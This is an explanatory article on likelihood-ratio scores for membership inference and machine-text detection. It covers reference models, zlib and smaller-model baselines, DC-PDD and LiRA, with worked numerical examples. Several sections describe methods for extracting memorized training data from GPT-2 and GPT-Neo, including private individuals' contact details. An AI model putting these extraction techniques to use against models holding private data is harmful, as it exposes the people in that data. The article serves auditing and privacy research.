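# Likelihood ratios against a reference model: separating memorization and machine authorship from how predictable a text is

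## Why a low loss does not show that a text was memorized or machine-written

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Two tasks use these probabilities. Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data, which matters to authors who suspect that a company used their work and to auditors who check whether a model leaks private records. Machine-text detection means deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text, which matters to teachers and editors. Researchers have mostly studied the two tasks separately, but Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that the methods for both start from the observation that a model tends to give high probability to its training texts and to its own output.

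A language model can give a text high probability because the text is easy to predict, not only because it was memorized or machine-written. Most lawyers could finish the sentences of a standard software license, and so can a model whose training data never included that license. Methods for detecting memorization and machine authorship therefore compare the model's probability with a baseline, such as a second model, a file compressor, or the model's expected probability for text of that kind. How well this works depends on how closely the baseline reflects how hard the text is to predict.

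### From token probabilities to loss

Suppose each word in "The train leaves at noon" is one token, and a model gives these tokens the following (invented) probabilities, each conditional on the words before it.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| train | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| leaves | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The product of the five probabilities, 0.00001, is the probability of the whole text. Products over hundreds of tokens become too small to handle easily, so practitioners add the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum is 11.51. Dividing it by the five tokens gives the loss, 2.30 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 10, the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to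 ten options at each token. Loss and perplexity always rank texts in the same order, and some authors call the loss log-perplexity.

### Difficulty, signal and mismatch

Call the model in question the target model, and write L(x) for its loss on a text x. That loss has two parts:

L(x) = D(x) − S(x)

D(x) is the intrinsic difficulty of the text, and S(x) is the signal the investigator is looking for. In membership inference, D(x) is the loss expected from a comparable model that did not train on x, and S(x) is how much training on x lowered the loss. In detection, D(x) is the loss a perfect model of human writing would have on x, and S(x) is how far the target model's loss falls below that. The detection signal can be negative. Over texts of a given length, it averages zero or less when people wrote them and zero or more when the target model did.

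The loss on a text equals its difficulty minus the signal, so the loss alone determines neither. A loss of 2.0 fits a text of difficulty 2.0 with no signal, and it also fits a text of difficulty 2.8 with a large signal of 0.8. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where a single threshold on the loss groups easy non-members with true members.

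Even the lowest losses can be poor evidence that an example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes an image-recognition network trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures, with the other 25,000 pictures kept as non-members. Guessing "member" whenever the loss was low was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, slightly worse than chance. For the 1% with the highest losses, guessing "non-member" was right every time. High losses were therefore much better evidence of non-membership than low losses were of membership. The paper also tests a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained for twenty passes over half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. Language models usually make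 far fewer passes over their training data, yet thresholding the loss still identified members with only 50.0% accuracy, which is chance.

The usual remedy brings in a reference model, a second model whose loss on x, R(x), serves as an estimate of D(x). The estimate will be off by some amount m(x), the reference mismatch:

R(x) = D(x) + m(x)

Subtracting the target's loss from the reference's loss gives the difference score, and the difficulty cancels:

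R(x) − L(x) = D(x) + m(x) − D(x) + S(x) = S(x) + m(x)

The difference score equals the signal plus the reference mismatch, which is the baseline's error. The text's difficulty cancels completely, however large it is.

In an invented example, one text is license boilerplate that was never in the target model's training data, and the other is a list of names that was.

| Text | Target loss | Reference loss | Difference score |
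|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate (non-member) | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| List of names (member) | 3.10 | 3.60 | 0.50 |

The boilerplate has a much lower raw loss than the names, so a test based on raw loss selects the boilerplate. A test based on the difference score selects the names, because the reference model's loss is close to the target's on the boilerplate but much higher on the names.

Now suppose the reference model's training data held few licenses, so its loss on the boilerplate is 1.75 instead of 1.25. The boilerplate's score rises to 0.55 and it ranks above the names, although the target model has not changed. A mismatch does harm when it varies from text to text, and especially when it varies with the kind of text, because a constant mismatch would shift all scores equally and keep their order. For example, a reference model that is weak on legal prose makes all legal prose look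 memorized. If the reference model also trained on x, its loss on x is too low, so the mismatch m(x) is negative and part of the signal disappears.

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) generalize this subtraction in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*. They take any score meant to be high for members, compute it for the target, and subtract its average over models trained on other data from the same distribution. With the negative loss as the score, this gives the difference score above. Their reason is that a non-member can score high "simply because it is over-represented in the data distribution".

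The difficulty of a text is known exactly when its tokens are drawn uniformly at random. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on such strings. No model can get its average loss per token below the logarithm of the vocabulary size unless it has stored the strings, so the mismatch is zero and every bit saved is memorization. From the total savings, they estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For real text, they had to use a reference model, which was a larger model of the same family trained on a much larger dataset that included the target model's training data.

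Morris and colleagues' measure for a single text is also related to the difference score. A model can serve as a compressor, with a code length for x equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to x. The measure is the code length under the reference model minus the code length under whichever of the two models, target or reference, gives x the higher probability. When the target gives the higher probability, the result is the difference score multiplied by the number of tokens. Otherwise it is zero.

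### The membership signal as a difference between training runs

What S(x) means in membership inference needs a more careful definition, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, supply one. The counterfactual memorization of a text is the average performance on it of models trained with the text (in-models), minus the average performance of models trained without it (out-models):

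mem(x) = average over in-models of M(f, x) − average over out-models of M(f, x)

Their performance measure M was accuracy, the share of tokens in x for which the model's top prediction was correct. If M is instead the negative loss, the formula gives the average of S(x) over training runs, and D(x) is the out-models' average loss.

Measuring this takes many training runs, because the randomness of training hides the effect of a single text when only two runs are compared. The team trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia), giving each model a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. Rankings of documents based on separate groups of only 96 models agreed closely.

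Unusual texts scored highest, including text in capitals, tables, and passages that mix languages. One press notice in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that the in-models' accuracy on its tokens was 65 percentage points higher than the out-models'. A news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which were nearly identical apart from the company names and prices, scored under 0.04.

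The options notices scored low even though they were in the training data and the models predicted them well. The out-models had trained on many near-identical notices, so leaving out one copy made little difference. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). A model may therefore be able to recite a text that was certainly in its training data even when the membership signal for that text is close to zero. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the in-models failed to learn them. Memorization was highest for documents of intermediate difficulty.

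One can obtain an out-model, at some expense, by training a model without the given text. Detection has no equivalent, because nobody can train a model that matches the true distribution of human writing. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, doubts that such a distribution exists. The writing of a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild taking an exam and a scientist working in a second language hardly comes from one stable source. If there is no single distribution, D(x) in detection is not well defined until someone specifies whose writing is meant.

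### Two hypothesis tests

Statisticians would treat both tasks as hypothesis tests, which compare a null hypothesis (nothing of interest happened) with an alternative. The two tests, which Koike and colleagues write side by side, differ in what is random.

In detection, the model is fixed and the text is random. Under the null hypothesis x came from the distribution of human writing, and under the alternative it came from the target model:

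H0: x ~ P_human  H1: x ~ P_model

In membership inference, the text is fixed and the trained model is random. Under the null hypothesis the developer ran the training procedure on some random dataset D′, and under the alternative on the same dataset with x added:

H0: model ← Train(D′)  H1: model ← Train(D′ with x)

The chance element here is which other documents the developer happened to collect and how the random choices inside the training procedure fell out.

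The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from 1933, applies to tests of this kind. The tester chooses a tolerable share of false alarms, then computes the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when this ratio exceeds a cutoff that keeps false alarms at the chosen share. The lemma shows that no other test with the same share of false alarms catches more true cases.

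The lemma applies only when both hypotheses assign a definite probability to the observation and the investigator knows those probabilities. In detection, anyone who holds the target model can compute P_model(x), but no one can compute P_human(x), so a reference model takes its place. The difference score multiplied by the number of tokens is then exactly the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the target model and the reference model. The lemma's guarantee therefore covers tests of whether the target model or the reference model wrote the text, rather than whether the target model or a human did.

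In membership inference the observation is an entire trained model, and nobody can write down the probability of obtaining those particular weights. LiRA, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, reduces the model to one number, its loss on x, and estimates how that number is distributed among in-models and out-models. It assumes that the distributions are Gaussian after a rescaling. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the test may no longer be the best one if the true losses are not Gaussian. The plain difference score is cruder still, since it ignores how much the out-models' losses vary. A target loss 0.3 below the out-models' average is remarkable if their losses typically differ by 0.05, but not if they typically differ by 0.5. Koike and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratios of the two tasks coincide for an idealized model that reproduces exactly how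 often each text occurs in its training data.

One result supports using the raw loss. In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) consider a game in which both the model and the record are drawn afresh each round. Under certain assumptions, the likelihood-ratio test for that game is approximately a constant threshold on the loss. But an author asking about one novel has a fixed record. For that case, Ye and colleagues let the threshold depend on the record, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a low loss for that text.

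Even a perfect likelihood ratio can be a poor test when observations have similar probabilities under both hypotheses. Schnell calculates that when human and machine texts are equally common, the smallest possible error rate for detection is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. With TV at 0.8, even the best classifier working from the text alone mislabels one text in ten.

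### Subtracting and dividing

Many published scores divide by the baseline instead of subtracting it. In the formulas Koike and colleagues list, the classic reference-model attack is a difference of log-probabilities, while the attack based on zlib (a common file compressor) and the detector Binoculars each divide the target's loss by a baseline. A low quotient suggests memorization or machine authorship, depending on the score.

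The two operations can disagree. For example, one text might have a target loss of 2.0 against a baseline of 2.4, and another 4.0 against 4.5.

| Text | Target loss | Baseline | Difference | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier text | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Harder text | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Subtraction ranks the harder text as more suspicious, whereas division ranks the easier one as more suspicious. With a perfect baseline, the quotient equals 1 − S(x)/D(x), so it measures the signal as a fraction of the difficulty. A saving of half a nat therefore counts twice as much on a text of difficulty 2 as on a text of difficulty 4.

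Whether to subtract the baseline or divide by it depends on how the baseline errs. If the reference model is worse than it should be by a constant 0.2 nats, subtraction shifts every score equally and preserves the ranking. If it is worse by a constant 10%, a text with no signal gets a difference score of 0.1 × D(x), which grows with difficulty, so hard texts look memorized. Dividing gives every such text the same quotient, about 0.91. Division also works with baselines in other units, such as the length in bytes of a compressed file. But it loses the Neyman–Pearson guarantee, because a ratio of two logarithms is not the logarithm of a ratio. Koike and colleagues class zlib and Binoculars among the approximations of the likelihood ratio. That seems a fair description of the baselines' purpose, but a loose one of the arithmetic.

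### Which errors count

The most common measure of how well a score works is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive (a member, or a machine-written text) scores above a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate, the share of positives that the test correctly flags, against the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold is loosened.

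The AUC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but for the same reason it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues observe that more than half of the area comes from false-positive rates above 50%. Accuracy has a related defect, which they illustrate with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right about each person with probability 50.05%. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. By that measure, the loss threshold on CIFAR-10 identified no members, despite its 60% accuracy. AUC and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When Watson and colleagues subtracted a reference loss on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.676 to 0.731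 while accuracy fell from 0.712 to 0.657.

When a detector is used to accuse people, its false-positive rate matters most, because innocent cases usually far outnumber guilty ones. Schnell imagines running a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones on 10,000 essays, of which 1% are machine-written. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays and about 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its accusations are correct. If half of the essays were machine-written, 95% of its accusations would be correct. In the 1% case, a detector that caught only half of the machine-written essays but flagged just 0.1% of human ones would make 50 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so 83% would be correct.

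Setting a threshold for a given false-positive rate requires the null distribution, which is the distribution of the score when the accusation is false. For detecting machine-written text, one can estimate it by scoring texts that people are known to have written, though a rate measured on journalists may not hold for schoolchildren. For membership inference, scoring texts known to be outside the training data fails in principle. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the false-positive rate of an accusation about a text x is a probability over retrained models with x held fixed. Scoring other non-member texts on the one existing model does not measure that probability.

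They illustrate the gap with an extreme case. Suppose that a model not trained on x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss during training, and a loss of 1 on every other non-member. The test classifies a text as training data if its loss is below 0.5. It produces no false positives on the other non-members, but its true false-positive rate for x is 50%. Measuring that rate would require training the model repeatedly without x. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model such as ChatGPT without the training data and procedure, and the repeated training would also be expensive.

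## Finding memorized text in GPT-2's output with a compressor and a smaller model

A text's compressed length and a smaller model's loss on it are two of the least compute-intensive ways to estimate its difficulty. Both date back to an experiment on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover passages of the training data using only the model.

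The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it for roughly twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web pages, and its loss on those pages was only about 10% lower than on new text. The researchers suspected that a few texts had abnormally low losses despite the small average gap, which many people took to mean that large language models memorize almost nothing. GPT-2 suited the test because OpenAI had published the model but not its training data, so the researchers could not tune their method to the data, and OpenAI could check their results afterwards.

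### Ranking by perplexity alone

In the first attempt, the researchers gave GPT-2 only a start-of-text marker and had it generate 256 tokens, sampling each from the 40 most probable. They did this 200,000 times and sorted the samples by perplexity.

The samples with the lowest perplexity included training text, such as the MIT software license and the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, which turned up several hundred times. All of this text had probably occurred many times in the training data. Most of the false positives were repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over. Once a phrase has occurred a few times in a row, GPT-2 gives a high probability to another repetition, so the loss falls toward zero whether or not the text was in the training data. The model also counted from 1 to 100 with high probability.

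The team then added two sampling methods. One flattened the model's probabilities at the start of each sample and gradually restored them over the first 20 tokens, which made the openings more varied. The other started each sample with five to ten tokens from a web page. The researchers ranked all three sets of 200,000 samples by six scores. For each combination of set and score, they examined 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples, favoring the highest ranks and dropping near-duplicates. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI compared the candidates with the training data. The last three columns give the number confirmed out of 100.

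| Score | Calculation | Start marker only | Varied openings | Web-page openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity of the largest GPT-2 | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Small | Its loss ÷ loss of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Medium | Its loss ÷ loss of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | Its loss ÷ compressed length of the text | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowercase | Its perplexity ÷ its perplexity on the text in lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 |
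| Window | Its lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were distinct memorized passages. They included the contact details of private individuals and a random string of 87 characters that occurred ten times, all in one training document. Of the 300 candidates selected by perplexity alone, 51 were confirmed as memorized, compared with 141 for the Small score and 172 for zlib.

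The Small, Medium and zlib scores divide one loss by another, although the paper's introduction describes the method as a search for abnormally high likelihood ratios. The lowercase score is closer in form to a likelihood ratio because it is a ratio of perplexities, and the logarithm of such a ratio is a difference of losses.

The table measures how often high-ranking candidates were genuine, not how much memorized text each score missed. It also counts any passage that occurred in the training data as a success, including the MIT license, which a model trained without any one copy of it would predict just as well. A score with a higher count therefore doesn't necessarily estimate difficulty better.

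### What zlib measures

To compress text, zlib replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, if that occurrence is recent enough, and gives shorter codes to more frequent characters. It has no stored information about English and carries nothing over from one file to the next, so a sentence that most readers could finish takes about as many bits as an equally long one that nobody could predict.

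The numbers in this example are invented but realistic in size. Each of the four texts is 256 tokens long, and the columns for GPT-2, zlib and the smaller model show how many bits each uses to encode the whole text. For a language model, this is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of its token probabilities.

| Text | GPT-2 | zlib | Smaller model | GPT-2 ÷ zlib | GPT-2 ÷ smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
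| "I love you", repeated | 40 | 200 | 45 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Opening of the Gettysburg Address | 60 | 4,500 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Random identifiers, memorized | 200 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| New newspaper article | 1,100 | 4,800 | 1,250 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Ranking by raw loss puts the repeated phrase first. Dividing by the zlib length moves it down beside the newspaper article, because zlib also compresses the phrase well. But the Gettysburg Address now comes first by a wide margin, because any model trained on a large sample of the web would predict it well, while zlib can't compress it much. A newly written paragraph of stock legal phrases would move up the ranking for the same reason, as would much machine-written text.

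Carlini and colleagues report that the confirmed candidates found with the zlib score were mostly text with many copies in the training data, such as news headlines, license files and strings that recur on forums. Only one was a high-entropy sequence, such as a random identifier, compared with 13 found with the Small score and 10 with the Medium score.

The original score divides the average loss per token by the total compressed length. This caused no problem when every sample had 256 tokens, but with texts of mixed lengths it would make long texts look memorized. Dividing the total loss by the total compressed length avoids this.

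### Why a smaller model does better, and when it fails

A smaller GPT-2 trained on the same web pages also predicts repetition, ordinary English and the Gettysburg Address well. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that it would memorize fewer rare strings, so a large gap between the two models' likelihoods would suggest that only the larger model had memorized the text. In the example, the gap is much larger for the random identifiers than for the other texts.

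The team tested how memorization depends on model size, using a training document that listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 completed every link that occurred at least 33 times. The paper lists ten of these links. The medium model completed four of them unaided, and four more when the researchers supplied the first six characters of the missing part and searched its output more thoroughly. The small model completed only one, which occurred 359 times, and needed the same help.

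A text that the smaller model has also memorized won't rank high. The small GPT-2 would be a sound baseline for a link that occurs fifty times, but the medium one would often have memorized the link too. That may be why the Small score beat the Medium score under all three sampling methods, even though the medium model is closer to the target in its general command of English. An even smaller reference model brings the opposite problem, because a very weak model predicts all unusual text poorly, whether or not the target has memorized it.

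The lowercase score compares the largest GPT-2's loss on a passage with its loss on the same passage in lowercase, on the assumption that memorization depends on the exact form of the text. This works for passages with odd capitalization, and the score mainly found headlines and error logs. It cannot work for text that is already in lowercase or for scripts without capitals, such as Chinese, because the two losses are then identical.

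### Token frequencies as the baseline

A still simpler baseline is how common each token is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, were concerned that texts made of common words receive high probabilities and so pass for training data. Their score, DC-PDD, gives more weight to a rare token that the model predicts well:

α(i) = the smaller of −p(i) × log f(i) and a

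Here p(i) is the target's probability for token i given the preceding tokens, and f(i) is the token's share of a public corpus of about 15 gigabytes. The constant a is a cap that keeps a few tokens from dominating the average. The score averages α(i) over only the first occurrence of each token in the text, because later occurrences are easier to predict. A high score suggests that the text was in the target's training data.

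Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. Without the cap, and with natural logarithms, α is 4.1 if the token accounts for one in a hundred tokens in the corpus and 12.4 if it accounts for one in a million. A difference score would instead use log p(i) − log f(i), which is the log-likelihood ratio against a model that draws each token independently according to its corpus frequency, whereas DC-PDD's product can't be interpreted as a log-likelihood ratio.

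The researchers recommend a cap of 0.01. The common token then reaches the cap once its probability exceeds about 0.002, and the rare one at about 0.0007. Nearly every token contributes the same amount unless the model gives it a very low probability, so the score is close to a count of those improbable tokens. This may explain why the choice of corpus hardly mattered. The AUC for one target model stayed between 0.687 and 0.698 with one or ten gigabytes of web text or of legal decisions.

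Zhang and colleagues compared DC-PDD with the older scores on books, Chinese patents and Wikipedia articles. The table gives AUCs for four of their seven target models. A dash means that a score could not be applied.

| Score | GPT-3 (books) | Baichuan-13B (patents) | Qwen1.5-14B (patents) | GPT-NeoX-20B (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.635 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.707 |
| Lowercase | 0.671 | – | – | 0.680 |
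| zlib | 0.537 | 0.634 | 0.618 | 0.723 |
| Smaller model | – | 0.657 | 0.565 | 0.714 |
| DC-PDD | 0.725 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.766 |

DC-PDD did best in all four columns. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 34% of the books in GPT-3's training data, compared with 24% for the lowercase score and 19% for zlib. But the GPT-3 result depends on a cap of 10. With the recommended cap, DC-PDD's AUC was 0.676, barely above that of the lowercase score.

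The smaller-model score did worse than raw perplexity in two of the three comparisons where the reference had about half as many parameters as the target (0.565 against 0.599 for Qwen, and 0.658 against 0.678 for Llama-13B). It did slightly better than perplexity in the other three, where the reference was at least nineteen times smaller than the target. This pattern would be expected if the larger references had memorized much of the same text as their targets, but six comparisons are too few to establish this.

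All of these AUCs may partly reflect differences between older and newer texts, because the benchmarks separate members from non-members largely by date. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites evidence that a classifier using only the words of a text, without the model, can be almost perfectly accurate on widely used benchmarks of this type. It also cites evidence that membership scores often came close to chance when members and non-members were both from the same collection, the Pile.

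### Memorization as bits saved

The bit counts in the Gettysburg example are code lengths, so multiplying the difference score by the number of tokens and converting from nats to bits gives how much shorter the target's code is than the baseline's. GPT-2's code is shorter than the smaller model's by 2,400 bits for the random identifiers, 40 for the Gettysburg Address and 5 for the repeated phrase.

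GPT-2 also saves 150 bits on the newspaper article, which it never trained on, because the smaller model is worse at English in general. With zlib as the baseline, subtraction wrongly ranks the article above the memorized identifiers, since GPT-2 saves 3,700 bits on the article and only 2,300 on the identifiers. Dividing works better for both baselines because their errors grow with the amount of ordinary prose they encode.

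If the smaller model generated a text, the chance that a target model fixed in advance would save k or more bits on it is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This is because saving k bits requires the ratio of the target's probability to the smaller model's, P(x)/R(x), to be at least 2ᵏ, and that ratio averages at most 1 over texts drawn from the smaller model. The chance of saving 30 bits or more is therefore below one in a billion. However, the article's 150-bit saving is evidence only that the smaller model didn't generate it, which was already known because a journalist wrote it.

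Morris and colleagues use code lengths to separate two things a model can gain from a training text. Generalization is what it gains about text of that kind, and unintended memorization is what it retains about the particular text. Their example is a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do arithmetic will produce the number without having memorized it. With H for the length of the shortest description, the definitions are:

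total = H(x) − H(x | target)

unintended = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and target)

generalization = total − unintended

No program can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary text, so code lengths under the models take its place. Suppose a strong reference needs 1,000 bits for the newspaper article and 2,500 for the identifiers. The target needs 1,100 bits for the article, more than the reference, so unintended memorization of the article is zero. Unintended memorization of the identifiers is 2,300 bits. A reference stronger than the target thus removes the spurious 150 bits that the smaller model left in. However, Morris and colleagues' reference also trained on x and may have memorized part of it.

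The estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from training models on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token had 2,048 equally likely values, so each string contained 704 bits. With more strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then leveled off. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one million parameters could store about 5,100 such strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds because training may not find the best possible parameters.

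They also depend on the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own models. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other architectures or data.

On real text, unintended memorization grew with the size of the dataset until the model's capacity was full, then declined as the model came to rely on general patterns. The text that remained memorized was mostly rare. Of the twenty most memorized sequences in a mainly English dataset, seventeen contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. When the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages word for word hardly more often than passages they had never trained on, so an exact completion does not prove memorization, at least for short passages.

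The same experiments gave a rule for how well a threshold on the raw loss identifies members of the training set. The rule predicts the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here equals 0.5 for guessing. The score falls from 1 toward 0.5 as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. For a model of GPT-2's full size, the team chose three dataset sizes for which the rule predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and observed 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. Current models train on so much text that the rule predicts a score close to guessing. However, the rule describes the average text, while extraction is a search for exceptions to it.

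### Membership scores as a filter for extracted text

Researchers who have a model's training data can confirm an extraction by searching that data, without using a score. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) did this for several open models, generating a billion tokens from each. GPT-Neo 6B's output contained about 590,000 distinct 50-token passages from its training data. When the training data is secret, researchers still need a score to sort memorized text from the rest of the output.

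In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues tested how well such scores identify memorized text. They took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred once in the Pile, the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B. They gave the model the first half of each passage, generated 20 candidate continuations, and picked one by its score. With their best sampling method, they recovered the exact continuation for 50.8% of the passages using plain likelihood, 50.1% using zlib and 43.7% using the lowercase score. The best of the eleven scores, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely fifth of the tokens, reached 51.0%.

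The team then used the scores to decide whether the top pick was a real extraction. Likelihood had an AUC of 0.826 and zlib 0.822. The best score, with an AUC of 0.879, divides the loss on the continuation given the first half of the passage by the loss on the continuation alone, so the target serves as its own baseline. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it confirmed 41% of the real extractions, compared with 37% for likelihood. A repeat with 15,000 passages gave similar results. In that repeat, a classifier that used only the words had an AUC of just 0.642, so differences in vocabulary explain little of the scores' success.

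Dividing by the zlib length raised the number of confirmed candidates from 9 to 59 in the first set of GPT-2 samples, but it did not help here, probably because the false positives were of a different kind. In the GPT-2 study they were mostly repetitive texts, which a compressor is good at discounting. Here they were wrong continuations of real training passages. These resemble the right continuations in style and subject, so there is less difference in difficulty to correct for. None of the eleven scores used a smaller model, the better of the two GPT-2 baselines, so the comparison does not show whether one would have helped.

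## Training reference models to measure how hard a text is

A compressor and a smaller model are baselines that need little computing power, but neither behaves quite as the target would have if it had never trained on the text. An investigator with enough computing power can get much closer by training new models with the target's architecture and training procedure on other data of the same kind. Their average loss on x gets closer to the intrinsic difficulty D(x) as the investigator trains more of them without x.

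### Subtracting the average reference loss

Watson and colleagues proposed subtracting the average score of reference models and tested the idea on image and tabular classifiers. They trained each target model on half of a private dataset and kept the other half as non-members. In most experiments they trained one reference model, on separate data. The table gives the AUC of the loss before and after the subtraction. "Augmented" means that the models were also trained on altered copies of the images, which reduces memorization.

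| Dataset | Raw loss | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.542 | 0.648 |
| Hepatitis | 0.514 | 0.558 |
| Adult | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.505 | 0.519 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 0.812 | 0.844 |

The largest gain was about 0.1, on German Credit. The only drop, on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, was no larger than the variation between repeats. That classifier correctly labeled 94% of its training pictures but only 37% of new ones, so the raw loss already separated members from non-members well and there was little for a baseline to correct.

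There is also a theoretical reason to subtract. Watson and colleagues assume that the training procedure produces a given model with a probability proportional to *e* raised to minus its total loss on the training data. Suppose that the investigator knows all the training data except whether it included x. Including x then multiplies the probability of each model by *e* to the minus its loss on x, and a normalizing constant keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The log-likelihood ratio for a target with loss L(x) becomes:

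log ratio = −log(average over out-models of e^(−loss on x)) − L(x)

If the out-models' losses on x are all similar, the first term is close to their average loss, and the expression is close to the difference score. Losses here are summed over the text, not averaged per token. Under this assumption, the target's parameters matter only through its loss on x. Real training procedures satisfy the assumption only roughly, but it explains why simple subtraction can come close to the best possible test.

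### LiRA, step by step

When the out-models' losses vary a great deal, a difference of a given size means less. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, takes this variation into account. It has four steps:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of examples. Each text x in the pool then has about as many in-models as out-models.
2. Compute the loss of every reference model on x.
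3. Fit one Gaussian curve to the in-models' losses and another to the out-models' losses. This takes four numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each curve.
4. Compute the target's loss on x and divide the height of the in-model curve at that loss by the height of the out-model curve. A ratio above 1 favors membership.

The same reference models are used for every text in the pool, as in the counterfactual memorization experiments, so training compute does not grow with the number of texts.

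The Gaussian assumption reduces the number of models the investigator must train, because estimating a mean and a standard deviation takes far fewer observations than estimating the full shape of a distribution. For image classifiers, the losses are usually far from Gaussian, since most of them are close to zero. Investigators usually convert the probability *p* of the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values out. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

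On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on new pictures, LiRA identified about ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that some pictures are easier to fit than others, and that some have a wider gap in loss between models trained on them and models that weren't. Subtracting an average loss corrects for the first difference but not the second.

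### How much evidence one loss provides

Suppose that the out-models' losses on a text have a mean of 3.00, the in-models' losses have a mean of 2.90, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The target's loss is 2.88. That is 1.2 standard deviations below the out-models' mean and 0.2 below the in-models' mean. The curves are equally wide, so the ratio of their heights is:

e^(−0.2²/2) ÷ e^(−1.2²/2) = e^(0.72 − 0.02) = e^0.70 ≈ 2.0

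The observed loss is about twice as probable if the text was in the training data as if it was not. This raises a starting probability of membership of 50% to about 67%, and one of 1% to about 2%. The starting probability might be as low as 1% if the developer could have drawn on a hundred times more text than it used.

The standard deviation matters as much as the difference. In the table, the two curves get narrower while both means and the target's loss stay the same.

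| Standard deviation | Difference score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | about 40 million |

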